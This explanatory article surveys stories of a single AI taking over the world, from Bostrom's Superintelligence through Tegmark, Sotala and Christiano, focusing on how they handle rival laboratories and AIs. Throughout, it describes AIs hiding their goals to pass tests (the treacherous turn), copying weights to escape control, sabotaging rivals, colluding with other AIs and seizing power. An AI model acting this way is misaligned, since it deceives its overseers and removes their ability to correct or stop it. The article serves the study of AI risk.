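# Stories in which a single AI takes over, from Superintelligence to 2026, and how they treat its rivals

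## What is a single-AI takeover story?

A single-AI takeover story is a step-by-step account of how one AI could gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built it. Writers on AI risk use these stories to illustrate their worry that developers may one day build an AI that is better than people at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and hacking, and that this AI will pursue goals nobody meant to give it. Most of the stories begin inside one company or research project and end with humanity dead or powerless. A few are full fictions with dates and characters, while others are a few pages within a longer argument.

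The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the genre its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The physicist Max Tegmark followed with *Life 3.0* (2017), and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen with the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told the story of an AI named Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. Several shorter stories also appeared in 2025 and 2026.

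Several companies, in more than one country, are building advanced AI at the same time, with similar methods and often with staff who used to work for each other. Every story in which a single AI takes over therefore has to account for everyone else who might have taken over instead, or who might have stopped it.

### AI takeover and human takeover

Many stories about world domination through AI fall outside the genre because a person, not the AI, ends up in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover and human takeover separately. In an AI takeover, AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests disempower the people trying to control them. In a human takeover, whoever controls the AI uses it to rule. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may desert him. An automated army and civil service that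 always obeyed him would free him of that dependence, but he would still give the orders.

The two kinds of story share most of their assumptions. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert predictions into camps. Its "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, will gain overwhelming superiority over all others. Its "extinction doctrine" holds that humanity will lose control of the superintelligence. Both camps expect fast progress and enormously powerful AI, but they disagree about whether its operators can control it. A writer can therefore turn one kind of story into the other by changing whether the automated army obeys its general. In either case, a rival government has grounds to attack the leading project, because it loses whether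 or not the operators keep control.

Amadori and colleagues also note that AI takeovers vary widely. At one end of the range, where single-AI stories belong, one system cooperates for a while and then suddenly seizes power. At the other, people hand over the economy and the state piece by piece to many systems, without any seizure of power.

### The terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While the AI is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being good company and making money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

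If the AI cannot yet get away with this, it may hide the idea until it can. Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when an AI that behaved well while weak turns on its developers because it is now strong enough. A bookkeeper makes a treacherous turn if he keeps perfect accounts until he alone can sign the cheques, then empties the account. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against this danger, because a misaligned AI that understood its position would behave well too. Bostrom also describes a variant in which the AI does not try to survive. It malfunctions in a way that reassures its developers, who scrap it and place more trust in a successor with similar goals.

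A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training. Anyone who has them can run a copy of the AI, including someone who steals the file. *Summary of situational awareness the decade ahead*, a digest of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays on AI and national security, includes his warning that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if other actors stole the weights of an AI able to do any remote job. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company whose chatbot is talking to ten thousand customers may be running thousands of instances of one model. "One AI" in these stories can therefore mean a whole workforce, and a writer who counts the instances as one AI is assuming that they share a goal.

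Collusion means AIs cooperating against the interests of the people who deploy them. Suppose a bank uses one company's model to write its software and another company's model to check it. If the checker finds a back door and approves the code anyway because it expects a favour in return, the two models are colluding.

Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the takeoff time is how long that rise lasts. The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. For instance, an AI that finds a way to halve training time gets its successor sooner, and the successor then looks for further savings. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, places the start of this loop at a "crossover", when the AI does much of the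 work of improving itself.

The lag is how many months or years the nearest rival is behind the leading project. Say the leader's AI reaches human level in January and is far beyond it by June, while the nearest rival's AI reaches human level in April. The takeoff time is five months and the lag is three, so the leader is more than halfway through its takeoff when the rival's begins. If the takeoff lasted ten years, the same three months would hardly matter.

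MacAskill and Moorhouse have a small piece of mathematics that shows how a fixed lag can turn into a widening gap. They picture two economies on the same growth curve, with one ahead of the other by a time $c$. If the size of an economy at time $t$ is $e^{t^n}$, the leader is larger than the follower by a factor of

$$R(t) = e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}.$$

With $n = 1$, which is ordinary exponential growth, this factor stays at $e^c$. With $n = 2$ and $c = 1$, the growth rate itself rises, and the leader is about 20 times larger at $t = 1$ and about 150 times larger at $t = 2$. The follower still passes every milestone exactly one unit of time after the leader. This toy example leaves out everything a follower could gain from a leader by theft, hiring or reading its papers.

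A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Readers disagreed about real examples in the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post. One proposed the American atomic monopoly of 1945. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and could have survived the loss of a few cities. The first reader also proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, and the objection was that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and many local allies.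 The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that an AI would have local allies as well. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them and somehow in charge when the fighting stopped. Such a story would be hard to distinguish from a human takeover until the end.

Whoever has a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton. Bostrom defines a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would each be a singleton. A world government would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The alternative is a multipolar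 outcome, in which several powers, human or AI, remain and none rules the rest. Today's world of sovereign states is multipolar, and it would still be multipolar if a different AI ran each state.

### The plot most of the stories share

A company trains a new model that turns out to be much more capable than anyone there expected, perhaps at finding flaws in software. The model has a goal that its developers did not intend. It understands that they would retrain it if they knew, so it passes their tests and makes itself useful. It gets beyond their reach by copying its weights to outside computers or by quietly taking over the machines it already runs on. It then earns or steals money, rents computing power, and hires or deceives people to do what it cannot do itself. When it is strong enough, it removes the opposition, perhaps with an engineered disease or a coup, and then rules.

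Writers vary the order of events and how much space they give each. Bostrom divides his version into four phases, from a self-improving "seed AI" to the open execution of its plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse cover the middle of the plot in one sentence, writing that by the time anyone uncovers the scheme, the model could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down.

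### Where the rivals come in

Most of the suspense in this plot comes from the conflict between the AI and its own developer, which is also the part writers have worked out most carefully. The other laboratories are harder to handle because they can interfere at every step.

The first difficulty is that a competitor with similar chips and methods will probably produce the same unexpected ability, after a delay equal to its lag. To stay hidden, an AI that has learned to fool its developer's tests must also fool outsiders, who have other tests, their own AIs to run them, and a commercial interest in showing that a competitor's product is dangerous. If it escapes, another company's model may be guarding the computers it escapes to. It must also compete for money and chips with systems nearly as good as itself. A frightened government can attack it without matching its intelligence, since ordinary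 missiles destroy data centres. Finally, a singleton has no serious challenger anywhere, so one comparable AI under someone else's control is enough to leave the outcome open.

Rivals also raise the standard the winner has to meet. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, among them hacking, strategizing and social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. That includes other laboratories' AIs, so an AI that would have a superpower in a world of unaided humans may not have one if the runner-up is three months behind.

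In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) described an objection he had often heard, that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than everyone else combined, that there will always be other AIs only slightly less powerful, and that coalitions will form to balance the leader. He replied that the leader does not have to out-invent the world, because it can keep its own discoveries secret while using everything the others publish. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments was seriously flawed, and he explained the flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

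### Five ways to deal with them

A storyteller has five options, and a story may use more than one.

1. The winner outruns its rivals. Its takeoff is so short compared with the lag that nobody else has a comparable system when it moves. This is the simplest answer, and it makes the whole story depend on an estimate of speed.

2. The winner sabotages them. It might corrupt their training runs, wreck their hardware, or persuade a government to close them down. Amadori and colleagues describe the open version, in which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage stops all other AI programmes by threat or by force. An AI that does not yet have that advantage must work in secret. It has to find every serious rival, including those that governments hide, and each operation is another chance of getting caught.

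3. The winner gets its own copies into them. It could break into a rival's computers and replace or alter the model there. The rival might even do the work itself by stealing the leader's weights, which looks like a defeat for the leading company and is a success for the AI. There are then two laboratories on paper and one AI in both.

4. The winner makes a deal. Two misaligned AIs agree to divide the future between them, or to act together until humans are out of the way. This is collusion on the largest scale, and it puts the word "single" in doubt. It may still end in a singleton, because Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover many independent agents who all live under one self-enforcing code. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could make such agreements binding, for example through "treaty bots" that enforce a bargain even after both sides have come to regret it.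 Whether two AIs that deceive everyone else could trust each other for long enough to build one is another matter.

5. The story leaves the rivals out. They never appear, or a sentence places them safely behind and the plot moves on. In a short outline this may be no more than economy, but the reader cannot tell whether the ending would survive a competent second laboratory. It can also be hard to distinguish from the first option. "The others were months behind" may be a claim about speed that the author is ready to defend, or it may just be a way of getting them off the page.

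## How does Superintelligence get from one AI project to one ruler?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that one AI project could win by outpacing its rivals. He starts in chapter 4 with how quickly a machine of human-level ability could become far more able than any human, and in chapter 5 he compares that speed with how far apart competing projects are. He describes the takeover in chapter 6 and explains in chapter 8 why the developers might not see it coming. In chapter 11 he considers what happens if several powers remain after the initial contest.

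### How fast a machine improves

Bostrom begins with an equation for the rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ changes over time:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$O$ is optimization power, the design effort that goes into making the system smarter, with skilled effort counting for more. $R$ is recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make the system smarter through that effort. A student cramming for an exam can raise $O$ by hiring a tutor, but if she already knows nearly everything on the syllabus, $R$ is high and her marks will barely move.

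The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without assumptions about how its two terms behave. *Superintelligence 6* describes how Bostrom estimates the recalcitrance of each possible way of raising intelligence. Better diet and public health soon stop making people cleverer. Organizations are also hard to improve, since the world puts vast effort into it and becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Software could be much easier to improve. A project might lack only one insight, and finding it would bring a sudden jump in intelligence. A machine that learned to read well could take in most of what people have written, and its owners could buy it more hardware.

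One commenter under the same post doubted that these easy gains would still be available when a project reached human-level AI, because the project would surely have bought the hardware and had the machine read the internet long before then. The commenter was right about reading at least, because developers trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still poor at most human work.

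In Bostrom's account, optimization power, the effort applied to making a system more intelligent, rises twice. It rises first when a machine of roughly human ability attracts money and researchers. It rises again after the crossover, the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Suppose outsiders supply a constant effort $c$ and the system supplies effort equal to its own intelligence $I$, so that total optimization power is $O = c + I$. While $I is much smaller than $c$, a smarter system hardly speeds up progress. The crossover comes at $I = c$. Far beyond it, outside effort hardly matters and growth follows $dI/dt = I/R$, where $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement.

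This feedback does not guarantee an explosion. A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how much the outcome depends on recalcitrance. In each row below, the system starts at $I = 1$, already well past crossover.

| Recalcitrance as the system gets smarter | Growth equation | Level at $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with intelligence, $R = I$ | $dI/dt = 1$ | 1.9 |
| Stays constant, $R = 1$ | $dI/dt = I$ | 2.5 |
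| Falls as intelligence rises, $R = 1/I$ | $dI/dt = I^2$ | 10 |

If recalcitrance rises, the machine improves at a steady pace even though it does all its own research, because each problem is harder than the last. If recalcitrance falls, the equation's solution reaches infinity at $t = 1$. No real machine would reach infinity, but its growth could continue until something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, limited it.

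Bostrom thinks recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady around human level while optimization power climbs. He concludes that a takeoff lasting years or less is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* breaks his reasoning into ten steps, and its author does not think the argument holds. The most disputed step requires either explosive progress before crossover or a crossover close to human level. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, employees who spend 0.5% of their working time searching would save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. A company would have to supply a great many of its own inputs before such feedback mattered much.

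The earlier rise in optimization power is also open to doubt. Public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply in the early 1980s, but the same author found surprisingly little sign of the increase in several measures of how those technologies improved. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes; for example, a machine that designs an experiment in a second still has to wait for the cells to grow. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, the claim Bostrom most needs to show that rivals would drop out.

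### The lag against the takeoff

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes to days, so people can rely only on preparations they have already made. A reader's blog summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes his warning: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." A moderate takeoff takes months or years and allows some response, though people could not be confident it would be enough. A slow one takes decades or centuries, long enough to build new institutions and train people to run them.

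The length of the takeoff matters to rivals only relative to how far they lag behind the leading project. Bostrom estimates this lag from a table of past races for strategically important technologies, chiefly nuclear weapons and space flight. According to KatjaGrace's summary, the nearest follower was typically a few months to a few years behind. In the best-known cases, the first two countries to succeed were the United States and the Soviet Union.

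| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human space flight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

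These figures depend on what one counts as the same achievement. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the first American to orbit flew ten months after Yuri Gagarin. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not have a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955. The table also covers only a few races between two governments, so it gives only a rough idea of how far apart AI companies might be.

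If the leading project is six months ahead and its takeoff lasts three weeks, a takeoff that begins on 1 January is over by 22 January. The follower's takeoff would not begin until 1 July, so the leader has more than five months to prevent it. Bostrom thinks that with takeoffs this fast, two independent projects would almost certainly not be taking off at the same time.

If the takeoff lasts three years instead, the follower begins when the leader is one-sixth of the way through, and their takeoffs overlap for two and a half years. If takeoffs last many years or decades, Bostrom thinks it plausible that several projects will be under way at once, with none ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. He thinks moderate takeoffs could go either way.

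Overlapping takeoffs do not make the follower safe, however. Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff in which a project needs nine months to get from human level to crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lag, the leader finishes in month 12, when the follower is halfway through its own takeoff and still three months from crossover. People are still doing most of the work of improving the follower's system at that point. Bostrom says the leader could use this lead to disable the competing projects and establish a singleton.

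The gap in this example necessarily opens late. KatjaGrace points out that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly. Other laboratories read the same papers and buy the same chips. A project can pull ahead through improvements that nobody else has only after crossover, when the machine does most of the work of improving itself.

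Followers can also copy the leader. Bostrom suggests that even a project that closely monitored the leader might need months to switch to the leader's approach. One commenter, Larks, asked why a government with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another, DanielFilan, answered that the spies might take a while to accept that their own technology would not win, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. These reasons could explain some delay, but not a delay of months for a rival that already has similar chips and a stolen copy of the weights.

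Bostrom thinks a state that foresaw an intelligence explosion might monitor the leading projects or take control of them. It could watch a large project fairly easily, but it would have trouble finding a small one that had been secret from the start. Larks concluded from this that a government has a reason to join the race, because it can seize the most successful project more easily than it can find and ban every small one.

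The researcher Paul Christiano contributed a broader objection to KatjaGrace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, before a small group can use them to rule. The group earns more by selling its invention than by hoarding it, and if it does hoard it, the rest of the world does more research and catches up. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

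A commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that this standard was too high, because an AI might need to surpass only the world's armies, and it could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a company that had grown too rich than the company was to steal from others.

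Christiano granted that a very rapid and unexpected rise in ability could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He therefore disputed Bostrom's estimate of takeoff speed, not the comparison of lag and takeoff time that relies on it. His objection applies most strongly to moderate takeoffs, which leave time for a technology to spread and for governments to send in the police.

### The four phases

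Chapter 6 describes how an AI with a sufficient lead might take control. In the first phase, which Bostrom calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It depends heavily on its programmers at first but gradually takes over more of their work.

The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. This starts the feedback described in chapter 4. The AI now has the first of Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers, intelligence amplification, and can use it to develop the other five, which are strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. For example, a machine with no social skills can work out how to give itself some.

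The AI uses these abilities in the third phase, covert preparation. It uses its strategizing ability to make a plan that allows for opposition, and it hides how clever it has become and acts cooperative. If the developers keep it on an isolated computer, it may hack its way out or persuade one of them to connect it to the internet. It can then acquire hardware and money, legally or otherwise, and hire or persuade people to do physical work. Bostrom stipulates that the AI will not choose a plan that people today can already see would fail. This rules out many film plots, but it also makes the scenario harder to criticize, because a defender can always suppose that the AI has a better plan than the one described.

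The fourth phase, overt implementation, begins when the AI no longer needs secrecy. Bostrom suggests it might start with a strike, using a weapon the AI had secretly developed and spread around the world. He also allows for quieter methods, such as hijacking political processes or taking over weapons people have already built.

Other AIs enter the scenario at this point, as targets. The opening strike eliminates humanity and any automatic systems people have created that could offer intelligent opposition. Bostrom writes little else about these systems. During the covert phase they notice nothing, or at least do nothing, and none of them has a plan of its own or offers the leading AI a bargain. He treats them as part of humanity's defences.

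He can be this brief because a superpower, as *Superintelligence 8* explains, must exceed the combined abilities of everyone else, including rival AIs. An AI with the hacking superpower can therefore defeat all the defenders together, however good their software. The definition doesn't settle whether any AI will reach that standard, which depends on chapter 5's comparison of lag and takeoff time. A reader who doubts that one project will get so far ahead therefore has no reason to accept that its AI will have superpowers.

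Summaries of the book can easily lose this dependence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, derives the takeover from three premises. The first is that a seed superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. The second, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. The third, which follows from his instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with almost any goal have reason to acquire as many resources as possible. The map has no separate premise about competing projects and covers them only under the phrase "any resources", although Bostrom spends much of a chapter on why the leading project might get ahead of its rivals.

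The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different objection to the scenario in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom argues that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. His objection applies even without a rival AI, since a machine could be far more intelligent than its opponents and still be unable to command them.

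The strike would not settle the matter for good, either. Under KatjaGrace's post, a commenter named SteveG argued that another AI could survive unnoticed in some niche for thousands of years, and that clearing the planet of such machines could take a long time. Sebastian_Hagen replied that the winner need not clear them out, because its head start would let it watch the others and interfere only when one became too powerful. This would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though a rival's AI might keep running for as long as it stayed weak.

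### Why good behaviour proves little

The covert phase depends on the developers trusting an AI that intends to destroy them. Chapter 8 considers the natural objection that they could keep the AI in a sealed environment, observe it, and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replies that a misaligned AI would behave well too, because it would see that doing so would get it released.

He illustrates the danger with a story about progress in automation. Early systems, such as driverless vehicles, cause accidents, and smarter versions cause fewer. After years of this, developers conclude that smarter machines are safer. They then build a much more capable AI, test it in isolation, find it friendly, and take this as further confirmation. Their rule held for every earlier system because none of them could profit from deceiving the developers. Once an AI is strong enough to win, greater intelligence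 makes it more dangerous, and the AI makes its treacherous turn.

A calculation shows how much a test can tell the developers. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that their AI is misaligned, and that an aligned AI would pass their tests 99% of the time. If the AI is too simple to hide anything, a misaligned version might pass only 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

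$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 0.6\%.$$

If a misaligned version is clever enough to pass 90% of the time, the same calculation gives about a 9% chance that the AI is misaligned, hardly less than before the test. Repeating the test does not help much if the AI passes each time for the same reason. The test that was informative about a weak system is therefore nearly useless for a strong one, even though the developers have done nothing wrong in either case.

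Bostrom's argument shows that a well-behaved AI could still make a treacherous turn, but not that it is likely to. The 10% in the example came from outside the test, and someone who started at one in a million would think a turn almost as unlikely afterwards. Bostrom also assumes that the AI learns to conceal its goals before it is caught trying. An AI might instead have a motive to deceive while it is still bad at deceiving, and developers watching for this could learn a good deal.

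Bostrom's AI strikes once it is too strong for humans to stop. It can wait until then because, in his scenario, no other AI is about to overtake it.

### Having the advantage and using it

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may decline to use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. He thinks it may have had, or been able to get, such an advantage in military terms. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, or used its monopoly to negotiate a strong world government.

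American policy came closer to the second course. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed nuclear technology under a United Nations agency, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected the other members to outvote it. The United States did not attack, and its nuclear monopoly ended.

Bostrom gives several reasons why human governments hold back, and he thinks most of them would apply less to an AI. One is that people usually value a second fortune less than the first. Suppose a power controls 30% of the world's resources, and attacking would give it a 50% chance of getting all of them and a 50% chance of losing everything. An AI whose goal is to make as many copies of something as possible would value resources roughly in proportion to their amount. Peace would be worth 0.3 to it and the attack 0.5, so it would attack. Most governments behave more like a power that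 values resources by their square root. For such a power, peace is worth about 0.55 and the attack still 0.5, so it would not attack.

People also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the gain, are often unsure how strong their position is, and have to persuade each other. An American president in 1946 needed the support of generals, scientists and voters, many of whom would have refused to start another war. KatjaGrace remarked that even if the country could have dominated the world in this way, any small group inside it would have found that hard. An AI made of many instances with a common goal would have no such dissenters.

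The last reason is that a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union would have killed enormous numbers of people and might have led to a long war in Europe. A superintelligence with a much greater technological lead could perhaps win with little risk to anything it cared about.

These differences make an AI more likely to use its advantage, but how much more likely depends on the AI. A modest share of the world's resources could be enough to satisfy its goals. It could also be unsure whether it had an advantage, especially if a rival laboratory kept its best system secret.

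### A single ruler who comes later

In chapter 11, Bostrom considers worlds in which the takeoff produces several powers and no winner, and describes two main ways a singleton could still emerge.

The first is a second transition, in which a later breakthrough might again raise abilities so steeply that one of the surviving powers gains a decisive strategic advantage. For example, the first powerful machine minds might be emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains. Working at high speed, they might then invent a self-improving AI that surpassed them all. An advance in weapons or manufacturing might also give one power a decisive advantage.

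Whether a lead is decisive again depends on how it compares with the time a transition takes, which is now much shorter. Suppose two projects come through the first transition three days apart. That gap was too small to matter when the takeoff lasted years. But machine minds may now do research thousands of times faster than people, and the next breakthrough might take them six hours. The leader would finish it more than two and a half days before the follower started, so the same lead would become decisive.

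But Bostrom cautions that spying and imitation might speed up as much as research does. If a trailing project can steal a design in minutes, a three-day lead is worth no more than a lead of several years was among humans. The leader's advantage depends on how steep the second transition is compared with the general pace of events at the time, and faster general progress makes any one jump less exceptional.

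Bostrom suspects that a power would be more willing to use an advantage gained in this way. Its leaders would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so they would understand their position better than the US government did in 1946. If they were digital, they would also have less to fear from retaliation. Nuclear deterrence works because death is permanent, but a population of machine minds could keep backups and restore itself after losing nine-tenths of its members.

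The second route is a treaty. The powers might agree to unite to save what they spend on arms, avoid wars, and escape a wasteful race to claim the resources of space. A singleton could form this way without any power gaining a decisive strategic advantage over the others, and several rival AIs could survive as parties to the treaty.

Such an agreement would face old problems in a new form. The powers would have to settle how to divide the gains, and those that expected to win a later conflict would demand more. Each would also need to verify what the others were doing. This might be easier if AIs could inspect one another's code, but harder if they could disguise it. Finally, the powers would need to enforce the treaty. If they built a common agency strong enough to punish any member that broke it, they would have to make sure no member could capture the agency, since whoever controlled it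 would control everyone else.

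## How did takeover stories treat rivals between 2014 and 2024?

After *Superintelligence*, writers kept much of Bostrom's four-phase plot but changed the AI at its centre. In a 2017 story, the winner is a single program that rewrites itself in a locked room. By 2022 it is a trained model, running as thousands or millions of copies on other people's computers. The rivals in the earliest of these stories are ordinary businesses that the winner buys up, while later writers had to account for rival AIs.

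### A secret team with no competitor

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) opens with a story about people who use an AI to take over the world. The magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company, builds an AI called Prometheus. The team makes it extraordinarily good at programming AI systems and at first cares little about its other skills.

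Prometheus's makers start it at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at designing AI but vastly faster, and by ten it has redesigned itself once. By two in the afternoon, its fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks. That night they put it to work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, where every dollar they spend on rented computers earns more than two. They double their money every eight hours until they are making about $1 million a day, and take no more for fear of attracting attention.

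The team then founds a media company, and Prometheus makes its films and series. After three months the company takes in over $100 million a day. Front companies sell new batteries, drugs and robots. Free news channels win the public's trust and later use it to steer elections towards parties that shrink the state. Meanwhile, an alliance of the team's companies takes over the work of governments, and in the end a single power runs the planet.

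The team gains its lead by betting early on AI that designs AI, and protects it through secrecy. No second advanced AI appears in the story. Within two years the team's engineers make the best computer hardware in the world, which they use only to upgrade Prometheus. Television networks that cannot compete with free news sell their channels to buyers the team secretly controls. A few dictators resist and fall to coups or uprisings.

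The absence of a rival is odd, because the team believes it is in a race. Its members joined because they believed somebody less idealistic would otherwise build such an AI first. If anyone else was that close, they should appear during the years the takeover lasts. Prometheus first improves itself on ordinary hardware, so a competitor would need the right ideas but no special equipment. Outsiders even speculate that the media company has strong AI, which would encourage any competitor to keep trying.

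Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff time can be used to defend the story's treatment of rivals. Prometheus passes human level within days, so a project that reached that level a year later would face an opponent with a year of superhuman research behind it. But the leader still has to find the newcomer and stop it, and the team never looks for rivals.

The prelude describes a human takeover, since the Omegas give the orders throughout. They keep Prometheus off the internet and refuse to sell computer games, because a game needs full access to the player's machine and might give Prometheus a way out. Impett writes in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, that Tegmark insists Prometheus would escape sooner or later. The book's fourth chapter has a section called "Prometheus Takes Over the World".

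The AI would gain more from a breakout the later it happened. If it escaped on the first Friday, it would have to build everything itself. By the third year, the Omegas would already have beaten their competitors, so the AI would have only the Omegas left to defeat. It would also find data centres around the world whose staff do not know what they are running, and teams of scientists used to following research reports from colleagues they have never met.

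### More than one dangerous AI

Kaj Sotala, writing for the Foundational Research Institute, thought that discussion of AI risk focused too much on one scenario. Sotala listed four routes to a decisive advantage in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) and pointed out that an AI might follow more than one. For example, it could acquire power gradually and then find a way to make itself far stronger. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala asked whether an AI needs a decisive advantage before it turns against people.

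An AI might be mediocre at most things and still be dangerously good at biological warfare, hacking or persuasion. How good it has to be depends on the defences at the time. Sotala therefore defined a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious damage on a global scale, with ten million deaths or more. The full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, allows that such abilities could emerge anywhere between today's specialised systems and superintelligence.

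An AI without rivals has little reason to strike at this lower level, since it can wait until victory is nearly certain. An AI with rivals risks being shut out while it waits. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over if it moves today and a 60% chance if it can prepare for another year, but there is a 90% chance that another AI will stop it by moving first. Waiting then gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to attack now, although it will probably fail. Sotala added that some AIs might rebel without wanting to rule, perhaps just to get into a position where they could survive a stronger AI's takeover.

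He combined these considerations into four example scenarios, and other AIs have a different part in each.

| Scenario | AIs | Strategic advantage | What other AIs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | One | Decisive | Nothing |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | One | Decisive | They fail, because Google's adviser AI secretly sabotages rival projects |
| The gradual takeover | Many | Major | They share the running of society as people hand over more decisions |
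| The wars of the desperate AIs | Many | Major | They attack early and separately, each fearing a stronger one |

In the last scenario nobody wins, because people contain the AIs only after catastrophic damage. The failed attempt could still help the next AI. A second AI that got out of control might do far more harm because institutions would be in disorder and governments unable to plan together.

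Sotala wanted to answer critics who said the standard story contains too many specific details. A claim of the form "A or B or C" is at least as likely as any one of its parts, so listing more routes strengthens the case that something terrible could happen. It adds much less support to the claim that one AI will end up in charge, because only two of the four scenarios end that way.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) dropped the single winner. Christiano thought failure would probably differ from the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he described it in two parts.

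In the first part, people use AI to pursue what they can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and AI that learns by trial and error will get better at whichever works. Companies, investors and legislatures pursue their own measures in the same way. People slowly lose the ability to steer society, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

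The second part adds AIs that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, and performing well is an excellent way to gain influence, so training may favour such systems without anyone intending it. They spread through companies, law enforcement and armies, and behave well as long as society could recover from their misbehaviour. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to malfunction. The others now gain more by seizing what they can during the disruption than by doing their jobs, and the failures cascade.

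None of these AIs needs a lead over the others, or even an agreement with them. In much the same way, a bank can collapse when thousands of depositors who have never met all decide on the same morning to withdraw their money. Competition between states does not help either, because a country that slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily.

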